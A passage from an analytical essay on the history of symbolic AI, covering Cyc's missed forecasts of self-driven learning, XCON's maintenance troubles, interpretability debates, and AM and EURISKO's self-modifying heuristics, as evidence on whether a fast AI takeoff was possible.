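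At first, each assertion also had a number showing how certain it was. The team gave this up because dozens of people were making up numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules. Builders of expert systems had already ended up adjusting the fourth or fifth decimal place of such numbers so that one rule would slightly outweigh another. Cyc now collects the arguments for and against a conclusion and compares them.

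CycL can express statements about beliefs, wishes and other statements, but this expressiveness makes it slow to reason with. Lenat's team therefore wrote special-purpose reasoners, each fast at one kind of problem. For example, a reasoner for mutually exclusive categories can go straight from "Rex is a dog" to "Rex is not a cat". Even Cyc's methods of reasoning thus grew by many small additions, from two such reasoners in 1986 to about 20 by 1990 and eventually more than 1,100. The reasoners share their partial results, so one can continue where another gets stuck. By 2007 the staff had noticed that Cyc ran faster without its most general reasoner, and in 2010 they turned it off completely.

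### The takeoff that Lenat forecast

Lenat's plan had three stages. First, people would enter common sense by hand. Then Cyc would learn by reading and by talking to people, and each new fact would help it understand more of the next text. Finally, when it had learned what humanity knows, it would run its own experiments.

A simple model shows how this could speed up. Let K be the number of assertions in the knowledge base, h the number that staff enter each year, and a the rate at which the program adds more by reading, as a share of what it already contains:

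dK/dt = h + aK

Before the program can read, a is zero and K grows in a straight line. If reading begins when K has reached K₀, then t years later:

K = (K₀ + h/a)e^(at) − h/a

Suppose that staff enter 100,000 assertions a year, and that reading begins when the knowledge base contains 1 million, with a = 0.5. Five years later it contains 14.4 million assertions, and after ten years 178 million. With hand entry alone, it would contain 1.5 million and 2 million.

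The first year of reading adds about 780,000 assertions. By AI Impacts' measure, that is a discontinuity of about seven years, or about 18 years with a = 1. A large stock of facts could therefore produce a jump without anybody having a new idea at that moment, provided there is a threshold above which the program can read.

Lenat kept forecasting that Cyc was about to reach that threshold:

| Year | Forecast | Outcome |
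|---|---|---|
| 1985 | The team would encode 400 encyclopaedia articles by 1988 and 30,000 by 1993 | The team turned to the common sense that encyclopaedias leave out |
| 1986 | Completing Cyc would take at least 250,000 rules and 1,000 person-years | Cyc passed both figures without starting to learn for itself |
| 1991 | Cyc would have about 10 million facts by 1994 or 1995 and could then learn more easily by reading | It had about 1 million assertions in 1995 |
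| 1995 | Hopes for language understanding and machine learning were "very high" for the next ten years | Staff were still checking new assertions by hand in 2023 |
| 2001 | Cyc would have 10 million assertions in 2002 and 100 million by 2007, and would know all that humanity knows by 2011 | It had about 15 million in 2015 |
| 2015 | The pump was 95 per cent primed | Cyc doubled in size by 2022 and still did not learn for itself |

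The forecast from 2001 was the boldest. Cyc then had about 1.5 million assertions after 17 years of work, or about 88,000 a year. Adding 8.5 million in one year would have equalled 96 years of progress at that rate, a 95-year discontinuity. But Lenat was counting on volunteers to enter most of them over the internet, so the jump would have come more from human labour than from self-improvement. The company released part of Cyc to the public as OpenCyc, and later launched an online game in which players judged whether statements were true. Neither brought in as much knowledge as he had hoped, and the company withdrew OpenCyc in 2017.

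### Growth, cost and customers

By 1995, according to Lenat, Cyc had taken a person-century of work. An obituary reposted in 2023 under the title *Douglas B. Lenat* put the total at more than 2,000 person-years and more than 25 million rules. The most detailed history is by Liu, in *Cyc*, an essay from 2025 that gives the final figures in this table:

| Year | Assertions | Total effort or cost so far |
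|---|---|---|
| 1995 | About 1 million | About 100 person-years |
| 2001 | About 1.5 million | About $60 million (by 2002) |
| 2015 | About 15 million | Not known |
| 2022 | About 30 million | About 2,000 person-years and $200 million |

These counts are rough, since some include simple facts and others only rules. Lenat thought the exact number was a red herring. Cyc contained about a thousand occupations, and the team used a single assertion to state that any two are unrelated unless one is a special case of the other. Without that assertion, they would have needed up to a million rules such as "surgeons are rarely masons". A well-designed knowledge base can therefore be smaller than a poorly designed one that contains the same information.

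About half of the company's early funding came from the American military and intelligence agencies. From 2004 to 2008 it ran a Terrorism Knowledge Base with more than 200,000 assertions about people, groups and attacks. An analyst could ask which terrorists were capable of learning to make a certain biological agent, and see the chain of reasoning behind the answer. Drug companies used Cyc to manage medical vocabularies. At the Cleveland Clinic, it turned doctors' questions about heart patients into database queries.

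MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reported that Cyc was ready for wider commercial use. Lenat said that most of the knowledge still to be added was in specialized fields such as finance or cancer medicine. Later customers included banks that wanted help with their computer systems and an oil company that wanted to predict equipment failures, which is ordinary work for an expert system. At a meeting in 2018, Cycorp's representative called it the last large expert-system company still in business.

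The Cleveland project is the best evidence that a shared store of common sense saves labour. Lenat said in 2019 that the project had required 120,000 new assertions, or about 0.5 per cent of the knowledge base. Of the assertions Cyc used to answer the doctors' questions, 95 per cent were already in the knowledge base before the project. So people could reuse the knowledge they had entered, as Lenat had hoped, even though Cyc didn't use it to learn more on its own.

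### Whether learning ever sped up

Nobody has published evidence that Cyc's learning began to feed on itself, at least in the way Lenat forecast. The knowledge base grew tenfold between 2001 and 2015, doubling about every four years. It then took about seven years to double again, although by then Cyc was supposed to have almost all the knowledge it needed for such learning to begin. The number of assertions added each year rose, but learning that fed on itself should have made the doublings come at least as fast as before.

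Output per person also rose slowly. The first million assertions took about 100 person-years, or 10,000 per person-year. The next 29 million took about 1,900 person-years, or roughly 15,000 per person-year. Liu estimates that the cost of a new assertion fell from about $5 to $0.70 after 2015, a late improvement that these averages don't show. Cyc's existing knowledge may finally have been making entry easier, but by then much of the work was for business customers, and a company's written rules are easier to formalise than common sense. A sevenfold gain over 30 years is less than 7 per cent a year, which many industries achieve just through practice.

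Cyc had some success at reading. In 1994, its grammar module could handle about three-quarters of the sentences in a typical issue of USA Today. In 2006, a system collected facts from text and used Cyc to check them, and about half the sentences it produced were correct. In 2009, Sarjant and colleagues increased the common-sense knowledge in a research edition of Cyc by about 30 per cent. They extracted possible facts with simple text-matching methods, and Cyc then rejected those that conflicted with what it already contained. This comes closest to what Lenat intended, because existing knowledge helped filter new knowledge. But people had designed the procedure, and it did not find further sources or better methods on its own.

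Lenat died in 2023. His last paper, written with the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, described people checking each axiom by hand before adding it to Cyc, and suggested that language models might help translate English into CycL. Common sense was meant to make reading possible, but nearly 40 years later Cyc still lacked a program that could read. The third stage, in which Cyc would do its own experiments, had not begun.

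### Why it did not happen

Cyc may still have contained too little knowledge. In the 2011 debate, Yudkowsky said that Cyc "was supposed to go foom, and it totally didn't". Hanson replied that it had never been clear how much knowledge was enough, and that Cyc apparently did not have enough yet. In a later blog post, he added that Lenat might instead have chosen the wrong content or format.

It is hard to test whether Cyc had too little knowledge without knowing how much is enough. The estimated threshold was 1 million axioms in the original plan, about 10 million in 1991 and perhaps 100 million in 2001. In 2015, 15 million assertions were supposed to be 95 per cent of what was needed, which implies a threshold of about 16 million. Cyc reached nearly twice that number. An enthusiast can still say that a typical adult knows 100 million things, but each missed forecast makes a higher threshold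 less convincing.

Cycorp's need to earn money might also explain a delay of some years. Lenat said in 2005 that perhaps half of its funding pushed the project in the direction it needed to go. But this doesn't explain why twice the supposedly necessary amount of knowledge had so little effect on learning.

More likely, Lenat chose the wrong representation. Turning CycL into correct but wooden English is fairly easy, and Cyc could do it by about 2000. Turning English into CycL is much harder, because English sentences rarely fit a formal language neatly. If an engineer writes "John gave Mary a book" as a relation between a giver, a receiver and a gift, there is nowhere to put "last August" or "in the library". Cyc's engineers solved this by treating the act of giving as an object to which they could attach any number of details, an idea borrowed from the philosopher Donald Davidson. But irony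 and metaphor pose harder problems of the same kind.

ABBYY, a software firm, had similar trouble. It spent more than $80 million on a machine translation system that converted each sentence into a universal representation of its meaning and then into the target language. By the early 2010s it had concluded that it could not compete with Google, whose statistical system had no such representation. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, calls Cyc "a magnificent experiment" and takes it to show that logic alone is not enough to capture the world. He does not object to symbols as such, since he has spent decades on a formal language of his own.

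Cycorp's secrecy makes it hard to judge how good Cyc is. Liu blames some of the project's failure on the company's secretive and insular culture. Cycorp removed most of its technical documents from the internet around 2015 and never published results on standard public tests. Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis, both sympathetic to symbolic AI, complained in 2015 that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of what Cyc could do. Some former employees have said anonymously that much of Cyc's apparent reasoning came from code that programmers wrote by hand for particular projects, but outsiders cannot check this claim.

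On this evidence, Cyc could be a better reasoner than its critics think, but a hidden takeoff is much less plausible. A program that could read and understand any text would have been worth a fortune, and Cycorp would not have needed people to check each new axiom. In *Doug Lenat, 1950–2023*, Marcus makes the more modest claim that somebody still has to do what Lenat attempted, though probably without Cyc itself.

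### The Bitter Lesson

The AI researcher Richard Sutton offered a more general explanation in a 2019 essay, *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that researchers like to build their own understanding of a subject into their programs, which is satisfying and helps at first but holds them back in the long run. General methods that keep improving as computing power gets cheaper eventually win, and the two most important are search and learning. Sutton's examples include chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In each, researchers spent years building human knowledge into programs that then lost to one that relied more on computation.

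Cyc fits this pattern well. Lenat wrote in 1995 that statistics could not settle what "they" refers to in "the police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence". Language models now handle such sentences routinely, and they learned to do so by predicting text, without first being given a million hand-written axioms. Common sense and language can therefore be learned together, and Lenat's vicious circle was less of a barrier than he had thought.

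The knowledge principle may be largely right about what an intelligent system needs, but Lenat was wrong to think that people would have to enter so much of the knowledge by hand. A language model contains a huge amount of information about the world, much of it absorbed from text that people wrote. Sutton's lesson therefore does not imply that knowledge matters little, though it is sometimes taken that way.

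### How the two debaters' predictions turned out

In 2023, a blogger scored the predictions from the Hanson–Yudkowsky debate that events had since tested, judging which man's readers would have been more surprised by what happened. Yudkowsky won clearly on Cyc. He had also been slightly more inclined to expect AI to arrive before anyone could copy a human brain into a computer.

Hanson was more accurate than Yudkowsky on several questions about how AI would develop. Yudkowsky had thought AI systems would differ so much in design that they could hardly share improvements. Hanson expected designs to converge, as they do in most technologies, and by 2023 almost everyone was using one type of neural network. Hanson had also expected hardware to matter more. Yudkowsky had guessed that a mind of roughly human ability could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or even 1996, but most of the progress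 between 2008 and 2023 depended on vastly more computing power.

The blogger thought that Hanson had done a little better overall, though giving a lot of weight to Cyc could make it a tie. He based this on the evidence available in 2023, and readers disputed parts of it at the time. Some doubted that language models share knowledge, since developers mostly train each new one from scratch. Others thought that the progress from one model to the next came from a few simple ideas and a lot of computing power, which is not quite what either man had predicted.

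The blogger left open how much human content matters. In 2017, AlphaGo Zero became the strongest Go program by playing against itself, without training on any human games. Yudkowsky took this as support for his view that a good architecture can do without centuries of human knowledge. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, and GPT-4, a far more general system, was trained on a large part of all human writing.

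Later systems provide evidence for both men's views. Developers still begin by training them on enormous amounts of human text, as Hanson's view would suggest. But after further training on checkable problems, the best systems now solve some that human experts had failed to solve, so human content has not set an upper limit on their abilities.

Hanson's view of Cyc has held up less well. In 2008 he expected serious AI projects to import Cyc's knowledge if knowledge was nearly as important as Lenat believed. He also wrote, in a comment on his post, that AI should be able to use Cyc well before it could use "random human writings". Instead, language models learned from the open web, and none of the leading ones needed Cyc.

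This weakens his argument that progress must be gradual because minds depend on content. People took centuries to produce that content in many small steps, but once it was written down, a learning program could absorb much of it in a few months of training. Cyc never had an equally good way of turning text into rules, but a rule-based program that had one might also grow very quickly.

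## The case that large rule systems are too opaque and fragile

Even if a rule-based program could turn text into rules quickly, it would soon have an enormous number of them, which may itself be a problem. A person can understand any single rule by reading it, but the program's behaviour depends on how thousands of rules interact, and nobody can work that out by reading them one at a time. If neither the programmers nor the program can foresee what a change will do, neither can find large improvements that are safe to make. Adding knowledge would then make the problem worse, because each new rule would make the next change riskier.

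### How a sensible rule can break a distant one

In classical logic, adding a rule can lead to new conclusions but cannot invalidate old ones. Practical programs usually give up this guarantee because they have to handle exceptions. Some rules apply only when a certain fact is absent, and the engine often has to choose between several rules that match at once.

Suppose the houseplant adviser contains these rules, and that it always finishes its diagnosis before it plans for holidays:

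1. If the leaves are yellow and the soil is wet, then record that the plant has had too much water.
2. If the plant has had too much water, then record that its roots may rot.
3. If the owner is going on holiday and there is no record that the roots may rot, then ask a neighbour to water the plant.

Plants often turn yellow for a few weeks after somebody moves them, and owners complain about false alarms. An engineer therefore adds a fourth rule:

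4. If the leaves are yellow, the soil is wet and the plant has just moved, then delete the record of yellow leaves.

When rules 1 and 4 both match, the engine applies rule 4 first because it is more specific. Rule 1 then no longer matches, so rule 2 never matches either, and rule 3 sends a neighbour to water a plant that may already have too much water. Rule 4 has nothing to do with holidays, and it will probably pass any test its author tries. The fault appears only when an overwatered plant has just been moved and its owner is about to leave.

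The engineer could add a dry-soil condition to rule 3, but neighbours would then stop watering bog plants, which need constantly wet soil.

A system of n rules has n(n − 1)/2 pairs that might interact. That is six pairs for four rules, 31,125 for 250 rules, and about 19 million for 6,200. Checking every pair isn't enough, because the holiday fault involves all four rules.

### What happened to XCON

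XCON, a program that configured computers for the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), grew from about 250 rules to 6,200 in eight years. DEC let customers choose from hundreds of parts, so most orders were one of a kind. XCON checked each order, added any missing parts and worked out where everything should go. Its engine, like the one in the houseplant example, preferred the more specific of two matching rules.

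John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University built the first version, called R1. His paper *The Formative Years* gives the number of rules up to 1980. The later figures come from *R1 And Beyond*, by the DEC engineer Polit; *Expert Systems*, by Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986); and *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, by Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987).

| Date | Rules | Stage |
|---|---|---|
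| April 1979 | About 250 | A prototype that could configure simple orders |
| September 1979 | About 750 | After five months of corrections from DEC's experts |
| June 1980 | About 500 | After a complete rewrite |
| December 1980 | About 850 | In use at all of DEC's American assembly plants |
| About 1983 | 2,500 | DEC's own staff maintain it |
| 1986 | About 3,500 | More than 50 person-years of work so far |
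| 1987 | 6,200 | DEC is writing a successor |

The last two figures may reflect different counting methods, since 2,700 new rules in one year would be a lot even for XCON.

McDermott had guessed that the prototype contained about half the knowledge it needed, but special cases took twice as many rules as the basic task. In a formal test in late 1979, XCON made 12 easily fixed mistakes on 50 orders. But from May to December 1980, staff filed problem reports on about 40 per cent of orders. About two-fifths of these reports concerned wrong or missing rules, so the rules caused trouble in roughly 16 per cent of orders. The other reports came from data errors or staff confusion.

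The 1980 rewrite took four person-months, longer than McDermott had expected. It made the program a third smaller and slightly more capable. About 100 of the old rules were unnecessary tests of whether a goal had been reached. The team eliminated another 150 or so by removing redundancy, finding more general rules and simplifying the strategy. McDermott concluded that adding knowledge a little at a time tends to make a knowledge base "convoluted", and he expected XCON to need at least one more rewrite.

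DEC planned for a group of 12 people to take over the program, including five to maintain and develop the rules. According to Polit, the group needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon before it could do so. Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system.

By 1987, about half of XCON's rules, some 3,100, were changing every year, or about a dozen every working day. Soloway and colleagues reported that XCON still performed satisfactorily but was becoming harder to change. DEC therefore developed RIME, a new rule-based language, and began to write XCON's successor in it. Bachant (1988) described RIME as a programming method that would help engineers design and develop the system, but admitted that people's understanding of XCON's task seemed incomplete, even though DEC used the program every day.

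The XCON project also divided the rules into modules so that each maintainer could specialise. *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* (Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues, 1993) explains that DEC's product knowledge had become too complex for one person to maintain. RIME and the modules changed how engineers organised the rules, but DEC kept using rules.

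XCON is good evidence that large rule systems become hard to change. The figure of 50 per cent a year is weaker evidence than it looks, because DEC's products kept changing and any program that described them would have had to change too. Wright and colleagues worked on a configurator at the telephone company AT&T, where some products changed almost as fast. About half the rules that DEC had added to XCON by 1986 covered new types of computer or new tasks, such as laying out cables.

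XCON could also absorb some large additions without trouble. In 1980, the team added about 150 rules so that it could configure incomplete orders twice, with and without the missing parts, and follow a customer's special requirements. These additions required almost no editing of the old rules. Opacity made XCON expensive to improve, but by 1986 it was configuring more than 97 per cent of orders for VAX computers, its original task. Bobrow and colleagues noted that engineers sometimes had to redesign a set of rules because new ones interacted with old ones, but they judged the high cost of maintenance well worth paying.

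### Code, world model and effects

A program's code is opaque if nobody can tell what its parts do. XCON did well by this standard because an engineer could translate any of its rules into English, whereas a single weight in a neural network usually can't be translated that way.

A program's world model is opaque if nobody can tell what its symbols stand for or whether the relations among them are correct. MYCIN, a medical program, had readable rules linking symptoms to diseases, but no model of how diseases cause symptoms. Researchers who used MYCIN's explanations to teach students were surprised by how little the explanations helped. The program lacked much of the reasoning behind its rules.

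The effects of a change are opaque if nobody can predict them. The engineer who added rule 4 understood the code and knew what yellow leaves were, but did not foresee the effect on holidays. A program with fully readable code could likewise fail to predict the effects of rewriting itself.

People who call a system "interpretable" often don't distinguish between these things. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) makes a similar complaint about machine learning research, where the reasons for wanting interpretability vary and sometimes conflict. It also questions the common assumption that simple linear models are interpretable and deep neural networks are not.

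### Whether the names do all the work

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that logical systems are no easier to interpret than neural networks. His essay, *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, starts with a small causal diagram that looks easy to understand. In it, the season affects rain and sprinkler use, either of which can make a pavement wet and therefore slippery.

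But the mathematics doesn't depend on the names. The same diagram could show how the season affects room temperature and exercise, how these affect sleep, and how sleep affects work the next day. If someone replaced all the names with random strings, as in Yudkowsky's test for Cyc, a reader couldn't tell what the program's conclusions were about. Wentworth argues that people mistake a familiar word for an understanding of what the program represents.

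For Wentworth, interpreting a system means connecting its internal parts to things in the world. Researchers might find a neuron that responds reliably to trees and conclude that it detects trees. With a logical system, they would have to take a symbol, ignore its name and show that it tracks trees. He thinks this is as hard as interpreting the neuron, and that the name "tree" only hides the difficulty. He suggests that people may be lucky that neural networks are winning, because at least nobody imagines that they understand neural networks.

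XCON partly supports Wentworth. About a fifth of the problem reports in 1980 came from wrong descriptions of components, so a part could have the right name in the database and still have the wrong properties. But DEC's staff could use the name to find the actual part, compare it with the description, and correct the error. People would not have this help with a program that invented its own symbols.

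One reader argued that a logical model with 5 parameters is clearly easier to understand than a neural network that needs 5,000 for the same task, but that nobody will understand either if they need a trillion and a quadrillion. On this view, Wentworth should have said that logical systems can be giant messes too. Another reader argued that a fair comparison would have to use logical models learned from data, since people could never write one by hand that matched a large network.

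That is a better version of the argument, and it applies directly to a rule-based AI that writes its own rules. However, it concerns people's ability to understand the world model. Replacing the names with random strings would not make it harder for a program to calculate which rules affect which others. Wentworth's argument therefore gives people a reason to distrust their understanding of such an AI, but not much reason to think the AI couldn't improve itself.

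### Whether inscrutability was inevitable

In 2025, Steven Byrnes, who had argued that AI lacks a simple learning algorithm, began an online exchange about whether advanced AI could ever have been easy to understand. He asked whether its programmers would have written facts such as "tires are usually black" directly into the source code. If so, they would have had to write a vast number of them, as Cyc's staff did. If not, the code would have to define an algorithm that learns them. That algorithm might be short and clear, but so was the procedure that trained GPT-3, a 2020 language model with 175 billion weights, and the resulting model was still inscrutable.

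Some participants thought people could still understand a large system if its learning algorithm stored every concept in a known format, with a known role in the system's reasoning. Nobody could read a billion concepts, but people could look up any one of them and see what it did. One participant imagined separate modules for forming beliefs, choosing actions and scoring the results, each simple enough for people to prove things about how the whole system would behave. Another thought that only the AI's values had to be readable, because a superhuman AI would inevitably understand things about the world that people don't.

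A sceptic replied that language models had turned out differently. Their knowledge and decision-making are mixed in one network, and nobody can detach the part that makes decisions and connect it to another store of knowledge. This shows that training doesn't separate the two by itself, but a design that separates them may still be possible, since the developers of language models never required one.

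Most of the participants cared more about safety than about the speed of takeoff, and their proposals would affect the two differently. Readable values might make an AI safer without helping it improve. A standard format for concepts could do more for self-improvement, because the program could find every part of itself that used a concept before changing that concept.

### Pixels and palm trees

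One programmer in the exchange argued that any adequate AI must be a mass of numbers. Images and sounds reach a computer as long lists of numbers. The program has to weigh many pieces of evidence in them, and it should answer with a set of probabilities because it can rarely be certain. Anything that turns those lists into those probabilities will look very much like a giant table of numbers, or matrix, combined with a few other operations.

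A former robotics developer made the same argument and challenged anyone who disagreed to write a LISP function that counts the palm trees in a photograph. A 4K image has about 8.3 million pixels, each with a red, green and blue value, so it contains about 25 million numbers. A rule such as "if these pixels are green and those are brown, then there is a palm tree" fails when the camera moves, the sun sets or a bus hides the trunk.

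No single pixel settles the matter, so the program has to add up a lot of weak evidence:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here, each x is the value of one colour in one pixel, and each w is a weight that sets how strongly that value counts for or against a pattern. A pattern that covers 10 by 10 pixels in three colours needs 300 weights. A thousand such patterns need 300,000, and these might only pick out edges and textures. Further layers would have to combine them into leaves, trunks and trees. In principle a person could choose every weight by hand, but the result would effectively be a neural network.

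Categories are also hard to capture in rules. A rule for identifying palm trees would have to exclude a lamp shaped like one but include a palm seedling with two leaves. The developer guessed that a huge workforce of superhuman AI programmers might manage to build a chatbot out of explicit rules, but anyone could defeat it by deliberately creating situations the rules did not cover.

A defender of rules answered that a neural network might learn to predict the planets' positions from 10,000 examples, but Newton's laws do it better with a few lines of algebra. Such rules could be especially useful where data are scarce, as when a robot has to learn a job by doing it. Another commenter denied that fuzzy categories alone make it impossible to reason about a system's parts. If a network had learned to add with a jumble of heuristics, a researcher who understood them might find a better set. This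 commenter thought the worse problem could be that each part of a network is involved in so many tasks that nobody can edit it without causing damage elsewhere, as with rule 4.

The argument from perception is convincing for tasks like recognising palm trees, since it is hard to see how a program could do that without a great many numbers. It is weaker for a program that rewrites its own code, because code consists of exact symbols and processing it doesn't require recognising images. An AI could also use a learned component for perception and pass the results to a rule-based reasoner. Such an AI would not be purely symbolic, but its reasoner might still be the part that improved suddenly.

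### Keeping a large program understandable

In another reply in the 2025 exchange, a commenter with an engineer's view of security argued that people make a complex system secure by restricting how they build it so that the result is easy to check, rather than building it any way they like and checking it afterwards. It can be fairly simple to prove that a program is safe if its programmers wrote it in a suitable formal language with that aim in mind, but proving anything about 175 billion numbers produced by training may be hopeless.

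The same participant used the Collatz conjecture to show that even very simple rules can be hard to analyze. The procedure starts with any positive whole number and repeatedly applies one of two rules. If the number is even, it is halved, and if it is odd, it is multiplied by three and then increased by one. Starting from 6, the sequence runs 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Starting from 27, it takes 111 steps to reach 1 and climbs as high as 9,232. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually leads to 1, and at the time of the exchange nobody had proved it despite decades of effort. Two readable rules can therefore have effects that nobody can predict. The participant advised using methods of construction that never produce such problems.

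AT&T's configurator, PROSE, put this idea into practice. Its engineers wrote their product knowledge in C-Classic, a language with only a few ways to describe things and no negation or general "or". These limits kept its reasoning fast enough to check new knowledge for contradictions, often before anyone ran the program. Wright and colleagues compared these checks to the way a programming language rejects the wrong type of data. Product experts could follow the descriptions with a little help, and they often corrected misunderstandings during reviews. PROSE kept nearly all of its product knowledge in one module and could use it either to design a configuration or to check one that a customer had designed.

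Other builders of configurators moved in the same direction. Neumann, in *Configuration Expert Systems*, examined XCON and three similar systems and concluded that configuration needed a very different architecture from the usual rule-based one. *A Short History of Configuration Technologies* describes later systems that separated product knowledge from problem-solving knowledge, so that engineers could change one without affecting the other. These systems still used explicit symbols, so their success suggests that much of XCON's opacity came from combining thousands of loosely organised rules, and that symbolic AI does not have to work that way.

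Dividing a rule system into modules can greatly reduce the number of interactions to check. If 6,200 rules can all affect each other, there are about 19 million pairs to check. If engineers divide the rules into 62 modules of 100, and modules affect each other only through fixed connections, there are about 307,000 pairs of rules within modules and 1,891 pairs of modules. This cuts the total by a factor of about 62.

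It is less clear that common sense divides into modules so neatly. A telephone exchange has a limited number of parts, and its makers decide how they fit together. In the houseplant example, moving house, watering and holidays were connected, and an engineer who put them in separate modules would have had to foresee the connection. Hanson's comparison of minds to cities relies on the same difficulty.

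### Improving a program without understanding it

Neural networks are the strongest evidence against the idea that opacity prevents rapid improvement. They have improved enormously even though nobody can read most of what a large network has learned. Training doesn't require anyone to know what the weights mean, because it calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the error, then adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it.

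Rules are harder to improve in this way because few changes to a rule are small. If someone deletes "and the soil is wet" from rule 1, the program will diagnose too much water in every plant with yellow leaves, including those dying from lack of water. No one can delete a tenth of the condition to see whether the advice gets slightly better. EURISKO had roughly this problem when it edited its own code. A rule system can therefore be more fragile than a neural network even if it is less opaque.

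The size of the change also matters. Suppose that each edit to a rule has a 1 per cent chance of breaking something elsewhere, and that the program cannot tell which edits are dangerous. The chance that m edits break nothing is:

0.99^m

If each edit a program makes to itself independently has a 99 per cent chance of being harmless, the chance that all the edits are harmless is about 90 per cent for 10 edits, 37 per cent for 100, and 1 in 23,000 for 1,000. A program that redesigned itself all at once would therefore almost certainly damage itself.

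A program that tests every edit and undoes the bad ones does much better. If a thousand edits introduce about ten faults and the tests catch nine out of ten, about one fault will survive. At one second per test, testing all the edits takes about 17 minutes. Opacity therefore doesn't rule out a fast takeoff if the program can improve through many small steps and each version works well enough to produce the next.

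A sudden jump from a single insight is harder to achieve with a program that keeps only the edits that pass its tests. The insight might require a new design whose parts are useless until all are in place, and the program would reject every part. People can sometimes make such a change because they understand what the finished design is for. McDermott's team did so when it rewrote XCON, but XCON had only 750 rules at the time, and the team had spent more than a year learning what those rules were for.

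Opacity is mainly a problem for seed AI that was supposed to improve by reading its own code, which is where rules seemed to have an advantage over learned systems. A symbolic program could still improve by trial and error, perhaps with a short, readable learning procedure that wrote rules nobody could follow, but it would then need very good tests. XCON got a steady supply of corrections from DEC's experts and assembly plants. Testing whether a rewrite has made a program better at finding future rewrites is much harder, because the answer may not be clear until many rewrites later.

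## What AM and EURISKO showed about programs that improve their own rules

Before he started Cyc, Lenat built two programs that used heuristics to make discoveries. AM used a fixed set to explore mathematics until it stopped producing useful ideas. EURISKO could also edit its heuristics, including the ones that did the editing. It was probably the closest that early symbolic AI came to a working seed AI, so its record is some of the best evidence on whether such a program's improvements help it make further improvements.

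### How AM worked

Lenat's doctoral thesis, *AM* (1976), treated mathematical discovery as a search guided by heuristics. The AM program began with about a hundred concepts from set theory, such as sets, lists, union and bags (like sets, but able to contain the same thing more than once). It stored each concept as a form with about 20 slots for information such as its definition, examples, generalisations and analogies.

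The definition was a short LISP program that tested whether something was an example of the concept. In slightly modernised notation, the test for "set of sets" was:

(lambda (s) (and (set? s) (every set? s)))

This means that s is a set and that every element of s is also a set.

A hundred concepts with 20 slots each gave AM about 2,000 small tasks, such as finding examples of bags. AM kept these on an agenda, which ranked them by how good the reasons for doing them were. It then repeated a simple cycle:

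1. Take the task at the top of the agenda.
2. Collect the heuristics that apply to it.
3. Run them, which may fill in slots, define new concepts or add tasks to the agenda.

AM had 243 heuristics. One of them applied to any operation f that combines two things of the same kind. It told AM to see what happens when both things are the same:

g(x) = f(x, x)

The rule of giving an operation the same input twice turns addition into doubling and multiplication into squaring. It also led to some simple theorems, such as that the union of a set with itself is the same set and that a number minus itself is zero. Lenat (1980) used this example in *The Nature of Heuristics* to show how one general rule can produce several discoveries.

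### From sets to prime numbers

AM started with a test for whether two lists were equal, but no concept of number. By loosening this test, it produced another for whether two lists were the same size. A heuristic called CANONIZE then searched for a way to rewrite lists so that any two of the same size would become equal. The solution it found was to replace every element with the symbol T, so that (cat, dog, fish) and (red, green, blue) both become (T, T, T).

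Lenat named these rows of Ts "numbers". AM then applied its existing operations to them. Joining (T, T) to (T, T, T) gives (T, T, T, T, T), which represents 2 + 3 = 5. Multiplication came next, then its inverse, which finds a number's divisors.

Another heuristic was to look at extreme cases, such as numbers with very few divisors. No number has zero divisors, and only 1 has exactly one. The numbers with two are the primes (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and so on), and those with three are the squares of the primes (4, 9, 25, 49 and so on). AM treated the primes as interesting because they came up in both cases.

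Ken Haase, an MIT researcher who later rebuilt part of AM, described a different route to primes in *Discovery Systems* (1987). In his account, AM found that some factorisations contained exactly two factors, made these into a separate concept, and looked at which numbers had them. Either way, AM then had a concept of primes that it could use elsewhere. It restricted addition to primes and found that the sums covered the even numbers. This is Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742.

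In its longest run, which took a couple of hours, AM defined several hundred concepts, about half of them reasonable, and found hundreds of relationships, most of them trivial. Each discovery drew on more than 30 heuristics, and nearly every heuristic contributed to dozens of discoveries. Lenat took this as evidence that he had not simply written one rule for each result he wanted. He later admitted that rules which seem general and obvious to a person might still be a disguised summary of known mathematics.

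### Why AM stalled

AM did worse as it moved further into number theory, because its heuristics were about sets. For example, it defined prime pairs, such as 11 and 13, in terms of primes, primes in terms of divisors, divisors in terms of multiplication, multiplication in terms of addition, and addition in terms of union. Of these concepts, AM had specific heuristics only for union.

A heuristic that worked well for sets could also be harmful in number theory. One such heuristic was to loosen any test that things rarely passed. In number theory, it led AM to define things like numbers that are both odd and even. AM also looked at prime triples, which are three primes spaced two apart, and conjectured that 3, 5 and 7 form the only one. This is true because one of any three numbers spaced two apart must be divisible by 3, but AM had no understanding of the reason.

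When Lenat added a few dozen concepts from plane geometry, AM got lost in the same way until he also gave it heuristics about geometry. He concluded that a program with fixed heuristics makes useful discoveries at a declining rate. The obvious remedy was to let the program discover heuristics as well.

### Heuristics that edit heuristics

*Theory Formation by Heuristic Search* (Lenat, 1983) added two steps to AM's method. The program should occasionally turn its experience into new heuristics and, more rarely, change how it represents knowledge. Lenat tried to build a program that did both, EURISKO.

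EURISKO stored heuristics the same way it stored numbers and spaceships, as units with slots. A heuristic that could modify units could therefore modify other heuristics, or itself. EURISKO scored each unit from 0 to 1,000 for how useful it had been, and adjusted the score as results came in. The code that chose what to work on next was also made of units, so EURISKO could edit it too.

The best illustration of learning about learning in Lenat's main report, *EURISKO*, published in 1983, concerns a heuristic called H12. H12 had often been successful, and under another rule, successful rules were worth generalising. To check quickly whether it might be relevant to a task, H12 used several conditions joined by "and". The program generalised H12 by changing the "and" to "or". The new version passed the quick check much more often but was actually relevant no more often, so it only wasted time.

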